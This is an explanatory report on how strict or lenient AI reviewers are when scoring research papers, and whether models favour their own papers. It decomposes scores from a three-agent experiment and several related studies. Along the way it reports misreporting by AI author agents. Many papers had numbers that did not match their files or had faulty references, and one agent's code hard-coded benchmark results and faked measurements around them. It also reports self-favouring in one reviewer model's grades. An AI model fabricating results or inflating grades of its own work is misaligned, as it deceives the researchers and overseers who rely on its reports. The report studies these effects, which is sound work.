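# Reviewer severity and self-favouring when AI models grade each other's research papers

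## What an AI reviewer's score is made of

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans its own steps, runs code and searches the web. Such agents can now carry a research project from the first idea to a finished paper, and the people who run them often use language models to judge the papers too. In this report, a reviewer is an AI model or agent that reads a paper and scores it as a referee for a scientific conference would. People who do the same job are called human reviewers. The reviewer sometimes runs on the same model as the author agent, which did the research and wrote the paper.

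An AI reviewer's score depends partly on the paper and partly on the model that gave it. Some models grade every paper strictly, and others grade generously. A model may also score its own papers more generously than it scores others' papers. Both habits can produce the same score, but they distort the results in different ways.

### How an agent writes a paper and a model reviews it

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical setup. They gave off-the-shelf coding agents a topic, such as computer vision or operating system design, and short written guidelines, then left the research to the agents. An agent first searches the literature and writes a proposal with a testable hypothesis. It turns the proposal into a plan that names datasets, baselines (existing methods to compare against) and ablations (runs with one component removed).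 Then it writes and runs the code, which produces logs and a results file, and writes the paper in a conference's format. The guidelines require every number in the paper to match the results file. At each stage the agent also scores its own work and revises it if the score is too low, for up to three rounds, so self-grading starts well before anyone reviews the finished paper. The AI Scientist, built by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) and described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, goes through much the same phases.

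To get a review, the operator gives a model the paper and a prompt, which can be very short. Each prompt in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) consists of a sentence casting the model as a reviewer for a named conference, a list of permitted scores with a label for each, and an instruction to use no other number. Zhang and colleagues used a much longer guideline. Their reviewers rate nine dimensions, including novelty, soundness, clarity and experimental rigour, before giving an overall score. They must run at least five separate searches before judging novelty. A paper is automatically rejected if it has invented references or numbers that differ from the results file.

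A reviewer can check that last point only with access to the files. A manuscript-only review gives the model just the paper's text, while an artifact-aware review also gives it the code, logs and results.

### What the numbers on the scale mean

Many of these prompts borrow their scale from ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main venues for machine-learning research. In 2026 its human reviewers chose among six values: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The version Zhang and colleagues gave their reviewers attaches these meanings:

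| Score | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Among the top 5% of accepted papers | Accept |
| 8 | Clear accept | Accept |
| 6 | Marginal | Revise |
| 4 | Below the threshold | Reject |
| 2 | Significant flaws | Strong reject |
| 0 | Trivial, wrong or fabricated | Reject |

The labels vary across studies. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) lists the official ICLR wording for 2017 to 2025, in which a 6 is marginally above the acceptance threshold, whereas under the guideline in the table a paper needs an 8. The older ICLR scale also had different steps (1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 in the prompts for 2023 and 2025).

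Each score stands for a recommendation. In its guide for human reviewers, ICLR asks them to decide whether a submission brings enough value and new knowledge to the community, and to recommend acceptance or rejection with one or two main reasons. That instruction doesn't define how much value is enough, so two reviewers can agree on all of a paper's strengths and flaws and still disagree about whether it deserves a 4 or a 6.

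A difference of one level on this scale can change whether a paper is accepted. ICLR (2026), in its retrospective on the year's reviewing, counted 5,355 acceptances among 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. Ratings cluster near the line between acceptance and rejection. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled acceptance as a cutoff on the mean rating, with just under four reviews per submission. It reports that, under this model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen human reviewer's rating moved by a single level.

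### Severity and self-favouring

Medical examiners were calling their strict colleagues hawks and their lenient ones doves long before there were AI reviewers. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency*, measured differences in strictness in a British clinical examination. Two examiners watch the same candidate with the same patient and mark independently, so any difference between their marks must come from the examiners. Across 10,145 candidates and 1,259 examiners, differences between candidates accounted for about 87% of the variance in the main effects and differences in examiner stringency for 12%.

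Researchers in educational measurement call this property severity, a tendency to score all papers lower than other reviewers do. The opposite is leniency. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied the idea to language models by having twelve of them grade the same 977 student essays three times each. This is a crossed design, in which every reviewer scores every paper. Such a design is rarely practical in human examinations. The clinical examiners overlapped only in pairs, so the analysis had to link them in chains (A with B, B with C). A full crossing is easy to arrange with AI reviewers, and Zhang and colleagues likewise had every agent review every paper.

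Self-favouring is the amount by which a model scores its own papers above what its severity and the papers' quality predict. Papers on AI judges mostly call this self-preference or self-bias, and their definitions compare texts of similar quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) defines self-bias as giving one's own outputs higher scores than equally good outputs from other models, where a reliable independent judge decides which outputs are equally good. For judges that pick a winner between two texts, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses the excess probability that a judge prefers its own inferior text to a similarly inferior one by another model. A model that rates its own papers higher because they are better is not favouring itself under either definition.

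### The score as a sum

These ingredients fit into one line:

score = overall level + paper quality + reviewer leniency + pair term + noise

In symbols, for reviewer *r* and a paper *p* by author agent *a*:

S(r, p) = m + q(p) + l(r) + g(r, a) + e(r, p)

The overall level, *m*, is the typical score across all reviewers and papers. It includes the effect of any habit that all the reviewers share. If every model in a group scores papers two points too high, *m* rises by two points, but no model looks lenient because leniency is measured relative to the other reviewers. Detecting a shared habit requires scores from outside the group.

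Paper quality, *q*, is how much better or worse a paper is than the average paper. Leniency, *l*, is the amount a reviewer adds to the score of every paper it reads, and it is negative for a severe reviewer.

The pair term, *g*, is the extra score one reviewer gives to one author agent's papers, beyond all of that. Self-favouring is the pair term when the reviewer and author agent are the same model, and it can be negative if the model is harder on its own papers. A same-family reviewer, which is a different model from the same developer's model line as the author agent, may also have its own pair term. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore include a separate family term in their equation.

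Noise, *e*, covers the rest and has two parts. The first is that a reviewer may give the same paper a different score on each run, which averaging several runs removes. The second is that a reviewer may react to a particular paper in the same way on every run, perhaps because of its topic, and only averaging over many papers removes that. Sunkavalli's essay scores give an idea of the proportions. Differences between essays, including the prompts they answered, made up about 60% of the variance, severity 16.7%, the reactions of particular models to particular essays 14.3%, and variation between runs 7.8%. Students had written the essays, so self-favouring could not affect the scores.

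The sum is a simplification. Scores come in steps of two, so a reviewer that is lenient by half a point cannot add half a point to any one paper. It lifts roughly one paper in four by a full step, and the half point appears only in the average. McManus and colleagues avoided the problem by modelling the odds of each mark:

logit(P) = C − T − M − E

Here *P* is the probability that a candidate receives a given mark, and the logit is the logarithm of its odds. *C* is the candidate's ability, *T* the difficulty of the test, *M* the difficulty of earning that mark and *E* the examiner's severity. The logic is the same as in the plain sum, except that severity is now subtracted. For mean scores over dozens of papers, the plain sum is usually good enough and much easier to read.

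### Two invented tables

Suppose two models, A and B, each write some papers and then review all of them. A reviewer-by-author table has a row for each reviewer and a column for each author, with mean scores in the cells. The diagonal shows the mean score each model gave its own papers. In both invented tables below, every paper deserves a 5 and the scores have no noise.

In the first, A is lenient by one point and B severe by one point. Neither favours itself.

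| Pure severity | Papers by A | Papers by B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 6 | 6 |
| Reviewer B | 4 | 4 |

In the second, the two are equally strict, and each adds one point to its own papers.

| Pure self-favouring | Papers by A | Papers by B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 6 | 5 |
| Reviewer B | 5 | 6 |

A gives its own papers a 6 in both tables. A reader who sees only that 6 cannot tell whether A is generous to everybody, A is generous only to itself, or A's papers deserve a 6. Ten more reviews from A would not settle which, because repetition averages out the noise but leaves the other terms unchanged.

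Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that two shortcuts also fail. The first is to compare A's score for its own papers with B's score for the same papers. In the severity table these are 6 and 4, but the two-point gap comes from A's leniency, not from self-favouring. The second is to compare A's scores for its own papers with its scores for B's. This cancels out leniency, but any real difference in quality is mistaken for bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate one another's selections of story ingredients. The model Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 4.88 on average and the others' 3.79, but nearly every other model also ranked Kimi's selections among the best, so the gap may at least partly reflect quality.

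The combined self-favouring of A and B is the lead that A's papers have over B's in A's scores, minus the lead they have in B's scores. This gives 0 − 0 = 0 in the severity table and 1 − (−1) = 2 in the self-favouring table. Two models are too few to determine how much of that 2 belongs to each. Both could favour themselves by one point, or A could do so by two points and B by none, given suitable changes in quality and leniency. With three or more models, the off-diagonal scores can determine quality and leniency on their own, provided no reviewer favours some of the other models over others.

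Even a correct calculation of this kind can mislead when a reviewer's leniency varies between papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) compared ICLR reviews that showed signs of a language model's help with reviews that did not. Papers written without such help averaged 5.12 from unassisted human reviewers and 5.37 from assisted ones, a gain of 0.25. Papers written with such help averaged 4.15 and 4.78, a gain of 0.63. After controlling for paper quality, the researchers found that assisted reviews were kinder to weak papers in general. Assisted papers were more often weak, so the 0.38 difference between the gains does not by itself show that assisted reviews favour assisted papers. The pair term includes any effect the other terms leave out, so a positive value is a reason to look further before calling it favouritism.

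### Order and pass marks

Suppose B's paper deserves a 5.5 and A's a 5. If A is one point too lenient with both, it scores them 6.5 and 6, and B's paper still ranks first. If A instead favours itself by one point, it scores B's paper 5.5 and its own 6, which reverses the order. Severity that applies equally to all papers doesn't affect any ranking, but self-favouring raises the reviewer's own paper relative to the others.

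For the same reason, statistics based on order don't measure severity. The twelve models in Sunkavalli's study all correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, which makes them look nearly interchangeable. But with a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the essays would have passed on the human scores and failed on those of the most severe of the cheaper models. A reviewer that severe is acceptable in a competition that takes the best tenth of the papers, but not under a rule that accepts every paper with an 8.

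Differences in severity leave the ranking of papers unchanged only if the same reviewers score all the papers. When different papers go to different reviewers, a strict reviewer lowers the scores of whichever papers it happens to get. In the clinical examination, each candidate met ten examiners, which evens out much of the luck of getting a strict or lenient one. McManus and colleagues still found that correcting for stringency would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates. 2.6% would have passed instead of failing, and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing.

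A panel combines the scores of several reviewers built on different models, which dilutes the effect of any one reviewer's severity or self-favouring. If one member of a panel of three adds a point to its own paper's score, the mean rises by only a third of a point. Averaging does not reduce severity that all three members share.

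## Having every model review every paper, and splitting the scores

Three models are the minimum needed to separate one model's self-favouring from another's. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment of this size, called ResearchArena, in which three agents each wrote 39 papers and then each reviewed all 117, including their own. The mean score each reviewer gave each author's papers forms a table of nine numbers, small enough to analyse by hand.

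The three reviewers differ far more in severity than in self-favouring. But one of them, Codex, scored its own papers well above what you would expect from the rest of the table. It may have favoured them, or it may have had good reason to score them higher, and the nine means alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Three agents, 117 papers and 351 reviews

Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on Moonshot AI's K2.5. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures may not hold for their successors.

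Each of the three agents made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics. Five of the topics, such as compiler optimisation and causal learning, needed only ordinary processors. For the other eight, such as computer vision and privacy in machine learning, the agents also had a graphics card. All three agents had the same hardware. The entire run cost about $1,000, or roughly $9 per paper, so even a small research group can afford to have every model review every paper.

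Each of the 117 papers received three artifact-aware reviews, for a total of 351. Reviewers had read-only access to the files, so the evidence stayed as the author agent had left it. The guideline had six versions for different fields, from machine learning to security, all with the same nine dimensions and even-numbered scale, on which 8 is the pass mark.

The guideline requires reviewers to check a paper's integrity by comparing every number in its tables with the results file, confirming that the code implements the method in the paper, reading the logs for signs of real training runs, and looking up the references. A paper is automatically rejected if it has invented references, false numbers, code that cannot produce the reported results, or missing code without an explanation.

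However, the rule requires a rejection but doesn't specify the score, and scores of 0, 2 and 4 all count as rejections. Two reviewers can find the same false number, both follow the rule, and still give scores four points apart.

The design also needs several authors. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026), which describes a system that writes bioinformatics papers, used a smaller crossed design. Three AI reviewers scored the same five manuscripts without knowing which system had written them. ChatGPT was the most lenient on every dimension and gave the papers an average of 9.24 out of 10 for reproducibility. Claude and DeepSeek found specific errors in four of the five papers, including missing random seeds, which other researchers need to repeat a run exactly. Although the reviewers differed in severity, they ranked the papers similarly, and all three put the same two at the top and the same one at the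 bottom. But self-favouring can't be estimated from these scores, because one system wrote all five papers and there is no second author to compare it with.

### How far apart the three reviewers are

Because all three ResearchArena reviewers read the same 117 papers, their overall means are directly comparable.

| Reviewer | Reviews | Mean score | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 117 | 2.89 | 0 to 6 |
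| Claude Code | 117 | 3.95 | 0 to 6 |
| Kimi Code | 117 | 5.69 | 0 to 8 |

Kimi Code's mean score as a reviewer is 2.8 points higher than Codex's, nearly one and a half steps on the scale. On average, Kimi Code rated papers close to "marginal", while Codex rated them between "significant flaws" and "below the threshold".

The range of a reviewer's scores matters as much as the mean for anyone who applies a pass mark. Codex and Claude Code never scored a paper above 6, while Kimi Code gave at least one 8. With a pass mark of 8, at least one paper would have passed if Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, but none would have passed with either of the others alone. No paper could have reached a mean of 8 across the three reviewers either, because two sixes and an eight average 6.67. The highest mean was 6.00, for Claude Code's study of token merging in vision models.

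*DeepInstructor* (2026) compared the scores that pairs of human reviewers gave the same ICLR submission on the even-numbered scale. Of 112,001 pairs, 34% agreed exactly, 46% differed by two points, and 20% differed by four points or more. The average difference between two human reviewers was therefore at least 1.7 points, compared with at least 2.8 between Codex and Kimi Code.

Besides differing in size, the two figures measure different kinds of disagreement. Much of the disagreement between human reviewers comes from chance and from individual reactions to a paper, and across many papers it raises some scores and lowers others. The gap between Codex and Kimi Code is an average over 117 papers, which cancels out most of that variation, so almost all of the gap is a consistent difference between the two.

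### Splitting the nine means

The table of mean scores has reviewers as rows and author agents as columns. Each cell averages 39 papers.

| Reviewer | Papers by Claude Code | Papers by Codex | Papers by Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Kimi Code gave Claude Code's papers 1.6 points more than Claude Code did, Codex's papers 1.7 more and its own 1.8 more. These gaps are almost constant, as expected if the two reviewers differ only in severity. Codex doesn't fit this pattern, because it gave scores 3.3 points below Kimi Code's on Claude Code's papers and 3.1 below on Kimi Code's papers, but only 1.8 below on its own.

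Zhang and colleagues published these means without splitting them into parts. The split below is calculated from their rounded figures and treats each mean as the sum of an overall level, reviewer leniency, paper quality and a pair term.

The overall level is the mean of all nine cells, 4.16. Each reviewer's leniency is its row mean minus the overall level. Codex's row averages 2.90, for example, so its leniency is 2.90 − 4.16 = −1.26. Claude Code's leniency is −0.22 and Kimi Code's is +1.48.

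Column means give the author effects in the same way. The effects are +0.41 for Claude Code's papers, +0.38 for Codex's and −0.79 for Kimi Code's. They are a proxy for paper quality, but only as these three reviewers judge it.

Adding the parts back together gives a prediction for each cell. For Codex reviewing Codex, it is 4.16 − 1.26 + 0.38 = 3.28. The actual mean is 3.9, which leaves 0.62 unexplained. Here is what remains in all nine cells:

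| Reviewer | Papers by Claude Code | Papers by Codex | Papers by Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +0.26 | −0.31 | +0.06 |
| Codex | −0.41 | +0.62 | −0.21 |
| Kimi Code | +0.16 | −0.31 | +0.16 |

All three values on the diagonal are positive, and Codex's is by far the largest.

The squared distances of the cells from 4.16 add up to 15.1. Differences between reviewers account for 11.4 of that (about 75%), differences between authors for 2.8 (19%), and the pair-specific remainders for 0.9 (6%). For guessing the mean of a randomly chosen cell, it is therefore much more useful to know who reviewed the papers than who wrote them.

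The percentages apply only to the nine averages. Individual reviews also vary around their cell's average, and the 15.1 doesn't include that variation.

### Predicting each model's score for its own papers

The 0.62 understates Codex's self-favouring, because the 3.9 that Codex gave itself also counts towards its row mean and its column mean. A high self-score therefore makes Codex look a little more lenient than it is and its papers a little better than they are, and only the remainder goes into the pair term. With three models, the row and column means absorb most of the effect.

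The remedy is to leave out the three self-scores and predict them from the other six scores. Codex, for example, gave Claude Code's papers 2.9. Kimi Code, which wrote neither set, gave Codex's papers 5.7 and Claude Code's 6.2, a gap of 0.5. If Codex scored the two sets with the same gap, it would give its own papers 2.9 − 0.5 = 2.4.

The same method also works with Kimi Code's papers, which Codex scored 1.9. Claude Code gave Codex's papers 4.0 and Kimi Code's 3.2, a difference of 0.8, so the predicted score for Codex's reviews of its own papers is 1.9 + 0.8 = 2.7. Averaging this with the earlier prediction of 2.4 gives 2.55. Codex actually gave its own papers 3.9, which is 1.35 higher.

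| Agent | Two predictions | Average | Actual self-score | Estimated self-favouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.5 and 4.2 | 4.35 | 4.6 | +0.25 |
| Codex | 2.4 and 2.7 | 2.55 | 3.9 | +1.35 |
| Kimi Code | 5.2 and 4.9 | 5.05 | 5.0 | −0.05 |

The mean of the three estimates is about +0.5. If the table is complete, a quicker way to get this number is to subtract the average of the other six cells (3.98) from the average of the diagonal cells (4.50), but this doesn't show how unevenly the three models contribute.

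The two predictions differ by 0.3 in every row of the table because of the algebra. Six cells determine five quantities (the overall level, two differences between reviewers and two between authors), which leaves only one independent check, repeated in all three rows. A plain sum of severity and quality does well on that check, reproducing all six scores that agents gave to other agents' papers to within 0.05 points. One check is limited evidence, though, and a table of five or six models would test the sum far more strictly.

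### How precise the estimates are

Kimi Code's 117 scores have a standard deviation of 1.32. If that is typical of all three reviewers, the mean of 39 scores has a standard error of about 0.2. Zhang and colleagues' project page supports a similar figure. It lists standard errors of 0.12 for the mean score of Claude Code's papers, 0.06 for Codex's and 0.16 for Kimi Code's. Each mean averages three reviewers, so a single reviewer's standard error is up to √3 times as large, or up to 0.21, 0.10 and 0.28 respectively.

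An estimate of self-favouring uses the self-score at full weight and the six other cells at half weight. Its standard error is then roughly

0.2 × √(1 + 6 × ¼) ≈ 0.3

Codex's self-favouring of +1.35 is more than four standard errors from zero. Claude Code's +0.25 and Kimi Code's −0.05 are each within one standard error of zero, so this experiment can't distinguish either from chance. The average over the three models is +0.5, with a smaller standard error of about 0.15, but almost all of that average comes from Codex.

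The 0.3 is a rough figure. It is probably too high in one respect, because the reviewers read the same papers, so differences in quality among an agent's papers cancel out of the comparison. It may be too low in another, because an agent's three attempts at one topic are likely to be similar and so carry less information than three unrelated papers. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, since each published mean may be off by up to 0.05. If all seven rounding errors shifted the estimate in the same direction, it could move by up to 0.2.

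The second decimal is unreliable. Kimi Code's row in the table averages 5.63, but its published overall mean is 5.69, a slightly larger difference than rounding can explain.

### Do reviewer effects dominate?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bias in their reviews comes mostly from each reviewer's general severity and only slightly from self-favouring. This is right on average, since the severity spread of 2.8 points is more than five times the average self-favouring of 0.5 points. The comparison of 75% with 6% is consistent with this.

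The average, though, describes none of the three models well. Two of them show almost no self-favouring, while Codex favours its own papers by 1.35, which is more than the difference between the mean scores Codex and Claude Code give as reviewers (1.06). This would be a serious problem for anyone using Codex to compare its own papers with others'.

The stronger evidence for Kimi Code's neutrality is that its score for its own papers is almost exactly what the other reviews predict. Zhang and colleagues also point out that Kimi Code doesn't give its own papers its highest scores, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three reviewers put those papers last. Kimi Code could have added a full point to its own papers, raising them from the predicted 5.05 to 6.05, and still scored them below the 6.2 it gave Claude Code's.

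Claude Code ranked its own papers first, but this may reflect their quality rather than self-favouring. Kimi Code also ranked Claude Code's papers first, by similar margins. Kimi Code scored them 0.5 points above Codex's papers and 1.2 above its own, while Claude Code scored them 0.6 above Codex's and 1.4 above Kimi Code's.

Only Codex scored Codex's papers higher than Claude Code's, by a full point. Kimi Code, the one reviewer with no papers in that comparison, scored Codex's half a point lower than Claude Code's.

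Self-favouring affects the overall result. Across the three reviewers, Claude Code's papers average 4.59 and Codex's 4.51, which is practically a tie. Codex's own score makes up a third of its papers' mean, so a surplus of 1.35 in that score raises the mean by 0.45. Removing the estimated self-favouring from both means puts Claude Code's papers a little over 0.4 ahead. The much larger differences in severity don't affect this comparison.

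Whether anyone should take the 1.35 out depends on where it comes from.

### An innocent explanation for Codex's scores

Codex's papers described their code and results much more accurately than the others did. Zhang and colleagues compared every paper by hand with its code and results and reported mismatches in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. The breakdown on their project page shows that these percentages count only papers with both a results mismatch, where numbers in the paper differ from the files, and a setting mismatch, where the paper describes components that the code lacks or settings that it didn't use. The percentages are higher when papers with either fault are counted.

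| Papers affected, out of 39 | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results mismatch only | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Setting mismatch only | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 12 | 2 | 30 |
| Any mismatch | 28 | 5 | 39 |
| Faulty references | 14 | 3 | 28 |

No Kimi Code paper fully matched its own files. The reference counts make the problem look worse than it is, since most of the faulty references had wrong author names or venues, and the cited papers usually existed.

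The code for one Kimi Code paper, on adapting vision models to new data, hard-coded the benchmark results and produced the "measurements" by sampling around them. Claude Code's faults were usually milder. For example, its paper on compiler passes reports results on 87 benchmark programs, but the files cover only 20. Codex mostly avoided such problems by running small studies and labelling them as pilots.

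The reviewers also differed in how well they checked the papers. Codex flagged the most fabricated results, followed by Claude Code, and Kimi Code flagged the fewest. Zhang and colleagues checked these findings and found that most of those from Codex and Claude Code were valid. Kimi Code's checks were the most superficial, and it sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

These facts could produce Codex's row without any favouritism. Codex reads the files closely, finds that most of the other agents' papers don't match them, and lowers those papers' scores as the guideline demands. It reads its own papers just as closely and finds little wrong. In a table of means, taking 1.35 points off everyone else's papers creates the same gap as adding 1.35 points to one's own. The calculation can't separate the two because it treats severity as a fixed amount that doesn't depend on what is in the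 paper.

The size is plausible too. A mismatch affects 13% of Codex's papers, 72% of Claude Code's and 100% of Kimi Code's, so Codex's papers have a rate 59 percentage points below Claude Code's and 87 below Kimi Code's, or 73 on average. Suppose that Codex deducts *d* more points for a mismatch than the other two reviewers do. To produce the whole effect, *d* would have to satisfy

0.73 × *d* = 1.35

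which gives a *d* of about 1.8. That is slightly less than one step on the scale, such as a 2 where another reviewer gives a 4.

Codex also seems to have scored its own papers one step higher than many of the others' papers. Of Codex's 39 papers, 26 have a three-reviewer mean of 4.67 and 11 have a mean of 4.00. Most likely, Codex and Claude Code each gave these papers a 4, and Kimi Code gave a 6 to those with the higher mean and a 4 to the rest. So Codex probably gave nearly all its own papers a 4, an ordinary rejection. Its averages of 2.9 and 1.9 for the others' papers imply many more scores of 2, which the guideline reserves for significant flaws. False numbers in a results table are a good reason to give a 2 rather than a 4.

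The scores of individual papers also show that the reviewers enforced the integrity rules unevenly. The compiler paper with the 67 missing benchmarks had a mean of 5.33. If all three reviewers had rejected it, the mean would have been at most 4, so at least one of them gave it a 6 or more. A Kimi Code paper on privacy and model compression had a mean of 0.00, so every reviewer, including Kimi Code, gave it a zero.

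The two predictions for Codex's self-score give some evidence against the innocent explanation. The comparison through Claude Code's papers predicted 2.4, which leaves a surplus of 1.5, and the comparison through Kimi Code's papers predicted 2.7, which leaves 1.2. If deductions for mismatches caused the surplus, it should be bigger where the gap in honesty is bigger. With *d* at 1.8, it should be about 1.1 through Claude Code's papers and 1.6 through Kimi Code's, which is the opposite order.

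The actual order is the opposite of the predicted one. But the standard error of the difference between the two surpluses is about 0.5, so the data are less than two standard errors from the prediction. The test is also harder to interpret because Claude Code as a reviewer also caught many mismatches, and its reviews enter only one of the two comparisons. The result is weak evidence against a pure integrity effect and doesn't rule one out.

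Shared taste is a third possibility. Empirical studies made up 87% of Codex's papers, 46% of Claude Code's and 10% of Kimi Code's. Codex's studies often had a question as the title and a narrow, carefully controlled design. A reviewer that thinks good research looks like this will prefer papers by a model with the same taste, and a model's taste is likely to be the same when it writes and when it reviews. Under the definition used for the pair term, this preference is self-favouring if it goes beyond what the papers' quality justifies. Unlike favouritism based on authorship, though, it would also benefit a controlled study by Claude Code.

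### The analysis that would decide

The released data are enough to separate most of these explanations. Zhang and colleagues published all 351 reviews, along with the papers, code, logs and results of their inspection. An analyst can therefore use individual papers to check whether Codex still scores its own papers higher when no mismatch is involved.

The simplest version uses only papers without any mismatch, 34 by Codex and 11 by Claude Code. It compares the gap between Codex's scores for its own papers and for Claude Code's with the same gap in Kimi Code's scores. In the full set, Codex's gap is 1.5 larger than Kimi Code's. If that difference drops to near zero in the smaller set, Codex was punishing false results. If it stays, the papers' honesty can't explain it. Kimi Code wrote no papers without a mismatch, so it can only be a reviewer here.

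Eleven papers are few. With a standard deviation of 1.32 for individual scores, the result would have a standard error of about 0.65, enough to detect a surplus of 1.5 but not one of half that size. A regression on all 351 reviews uses the data better:

S(r, p) = q(p) + l(r) − c(r) × x(p) + g(r) × own(r, p) + e(r, p)

The term *q(p)* is a separate quality value for each paper, which includes the overall level, and *l(r)* is the reviewer's leniency. *x(p)* is 1 if the human inspection found a mismatch in the paper and 0 otherwise, and *c(r)* is the number of points reviewer *r* deducts for it. *own(r, p)* is 1 when reviewer *r* wrote paper *p*, so *g(r)* is the self-favouring that remains after allowing for mismatches. Any deduction that all three reviewers make becomes part of *q(p)*, so the regression can only estimate how much more one reviewer deducts than another, which is enough to test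 the explanation.

Codex's *g* is the outcome to look for. A value near 1.35 would mean that deductions for mismatches explain none of the surplus, and a value near zero would mean that they explain all of it. A value in between is quite likely. The standard errors should account for the similarity between an agent's three papers on the same topic.

The values of *x(p)* should come from the human inspection. If the analyst used the reviewers' own reports of mismatches, a reviewer that overlooks faults in its own papers would make those papers look clean, and the regression would miss the leniency it was meant to detect. Faulty references need their own variable because they also lead to automatic rejection. A variable for empirical studies would test the shared-taste explanation, and Claude Code's 18 empirical papers provide a fair comparison group.

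The scores on the nine dimensions can also help explain why Codex prefers its own papers. Averaged over the three reviewers, Codex's papers scored highest on results integrity (7.94), reference integrity (8.41) and reproducibility (7.65), while Claude Code's scored highest on novelty (5.42) and significance (5.23). If Codex is only being strict about false results, its preference for its own papers should be large on results integrity and small on novelty and clarity, where mismatches are mostly irrelevant. Such strictness would be hard to reconcile with a preference of the same size on every dimension. Codex's overall scores could also differ because it gives integrity more weight than the other reviewers do. Regressing each reviewer's overall scores on its nine dimension scores would show whether this is the case.

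Even if *g* remained after all of this, we still wouldn't know whether Codex recognises its own work. Testing that would require new reviews with the author hidden. *PaperClaw* (2026), which compares papers from several automated research systems, describes a practical way to hide the author. Before its judge, a Claude model, sees a paper, the operators convert it to a uniform template and remove author names, acknowledgements, repository addresses and every mention of the system that wrote it. Artifact-aware reviews would need the same treatment for the code and logs, where an agent's file names, comments and other habits could identify it. The operators would have to do this without changing the numbers that the reviewer is supposed to check.

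## How strictness differs between models, and how to measure it

The 2.8-point gap between Codex and Kimi Code comes from one experiment with three models, one guideline and papers by AI agents. Other studies in which several models score the same texts have found gaps about as large, and some larger. The order of the models is far less consistent, and the same model can look strict in one study and lenient in another, because severity also depends on the model's version, the prompt, the review form and the quality of the papers.

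### A conference with AI reviewers

In October 2025, researchers mostly from Stanford University held Agents4Science, an online conference for papers with an AI system as first author. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored all 253 complete submissions on a scale from 1 to 6 (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). Newer models have since replaced all three, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

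GPT-5 gave a mean score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. The gap of 1.93 between GPT-5 and Gemini is 39% of the five points the scale covers.

The three models had the same prompt, which the organisers had tuned on past ICLR papers to raise the correlation between the models' scores and human scores. Tuning for correlation can improve how a model ranks papers without making a lenient model any stricter.

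Human experts also scored 79 of the papers without seeing the AI reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.91 points, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini rated one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable results.

These distances don't show how strict the models were on a typical submission, because the organisers picked the 79 papers for their high AI scores. To be picked, a paper needed an average of at least 4.0, so its three scores had to add up to at least 12. Even if Gemini gave the maximum of 6, GPT-5 and Claude had to average at least 3, compared with about 2.65 over all submissions. GPT-5 and Claude therefore tended to score these papers higher than usual. GPT-5 may have been much too harsh on the other 174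 papers, but there are no human scores to check this against.

### Three hundred conference papers

A larger comparison with human reviewers gives a similar order. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) used 300 ICLR 2026 submissions on matched topics: 100 rejected papers, 100 posters (the usual form of acceptance) and 100 orals (the small group of accepted papers chosen for talks). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed every paper once from the manuscript alone, with identical instructions and the 0-to-10 scale. The table shows the median scores.

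| Papers | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The median score for accepted papers (posters and orals combined) was 6 from the human reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 8 from Gemini. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but Gemini's scores were generally one step higher on the scale. Gemini gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8, while GPT-5.4 and Claude gave none of them that score.

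GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also powered Codex and Claude Code in ResearchArena, where Codex scored papers about a point lower on average. On the conference papers, the two models' median scores are the same in every category, although paired tests found small differences on posters and orals. These papers came without code or logs, so neither model could deduct points for numbers that don't match the files. Codex's severity in ResearchArena may therefore have come partly from such deductions, but the evidence is weak because the prompts and papers also differed.

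GPT-5.4 and Claude didn't differ detectably from the human reviewers on rejected papers or posters. Both were stricter on orals, though the evidence is stronger for Claude (p < 0.00001) than for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.03). Gemini was more lenient than the human reviewers on all three groups. A reviewer's severity can therefore depend on the quality of the paper, and a single average would hide this.

Some of the strictness on orals is probably an artefact. ICLR chose the orals partly using the same human scores that serve as the benchmark, so the group includes papers whose human reviewers happened to be generous. Any independent reviewer, human or AI, would tend to score those papers a little lower. The models also never gave a 10, which narrows the range of scores they use for the best papers.

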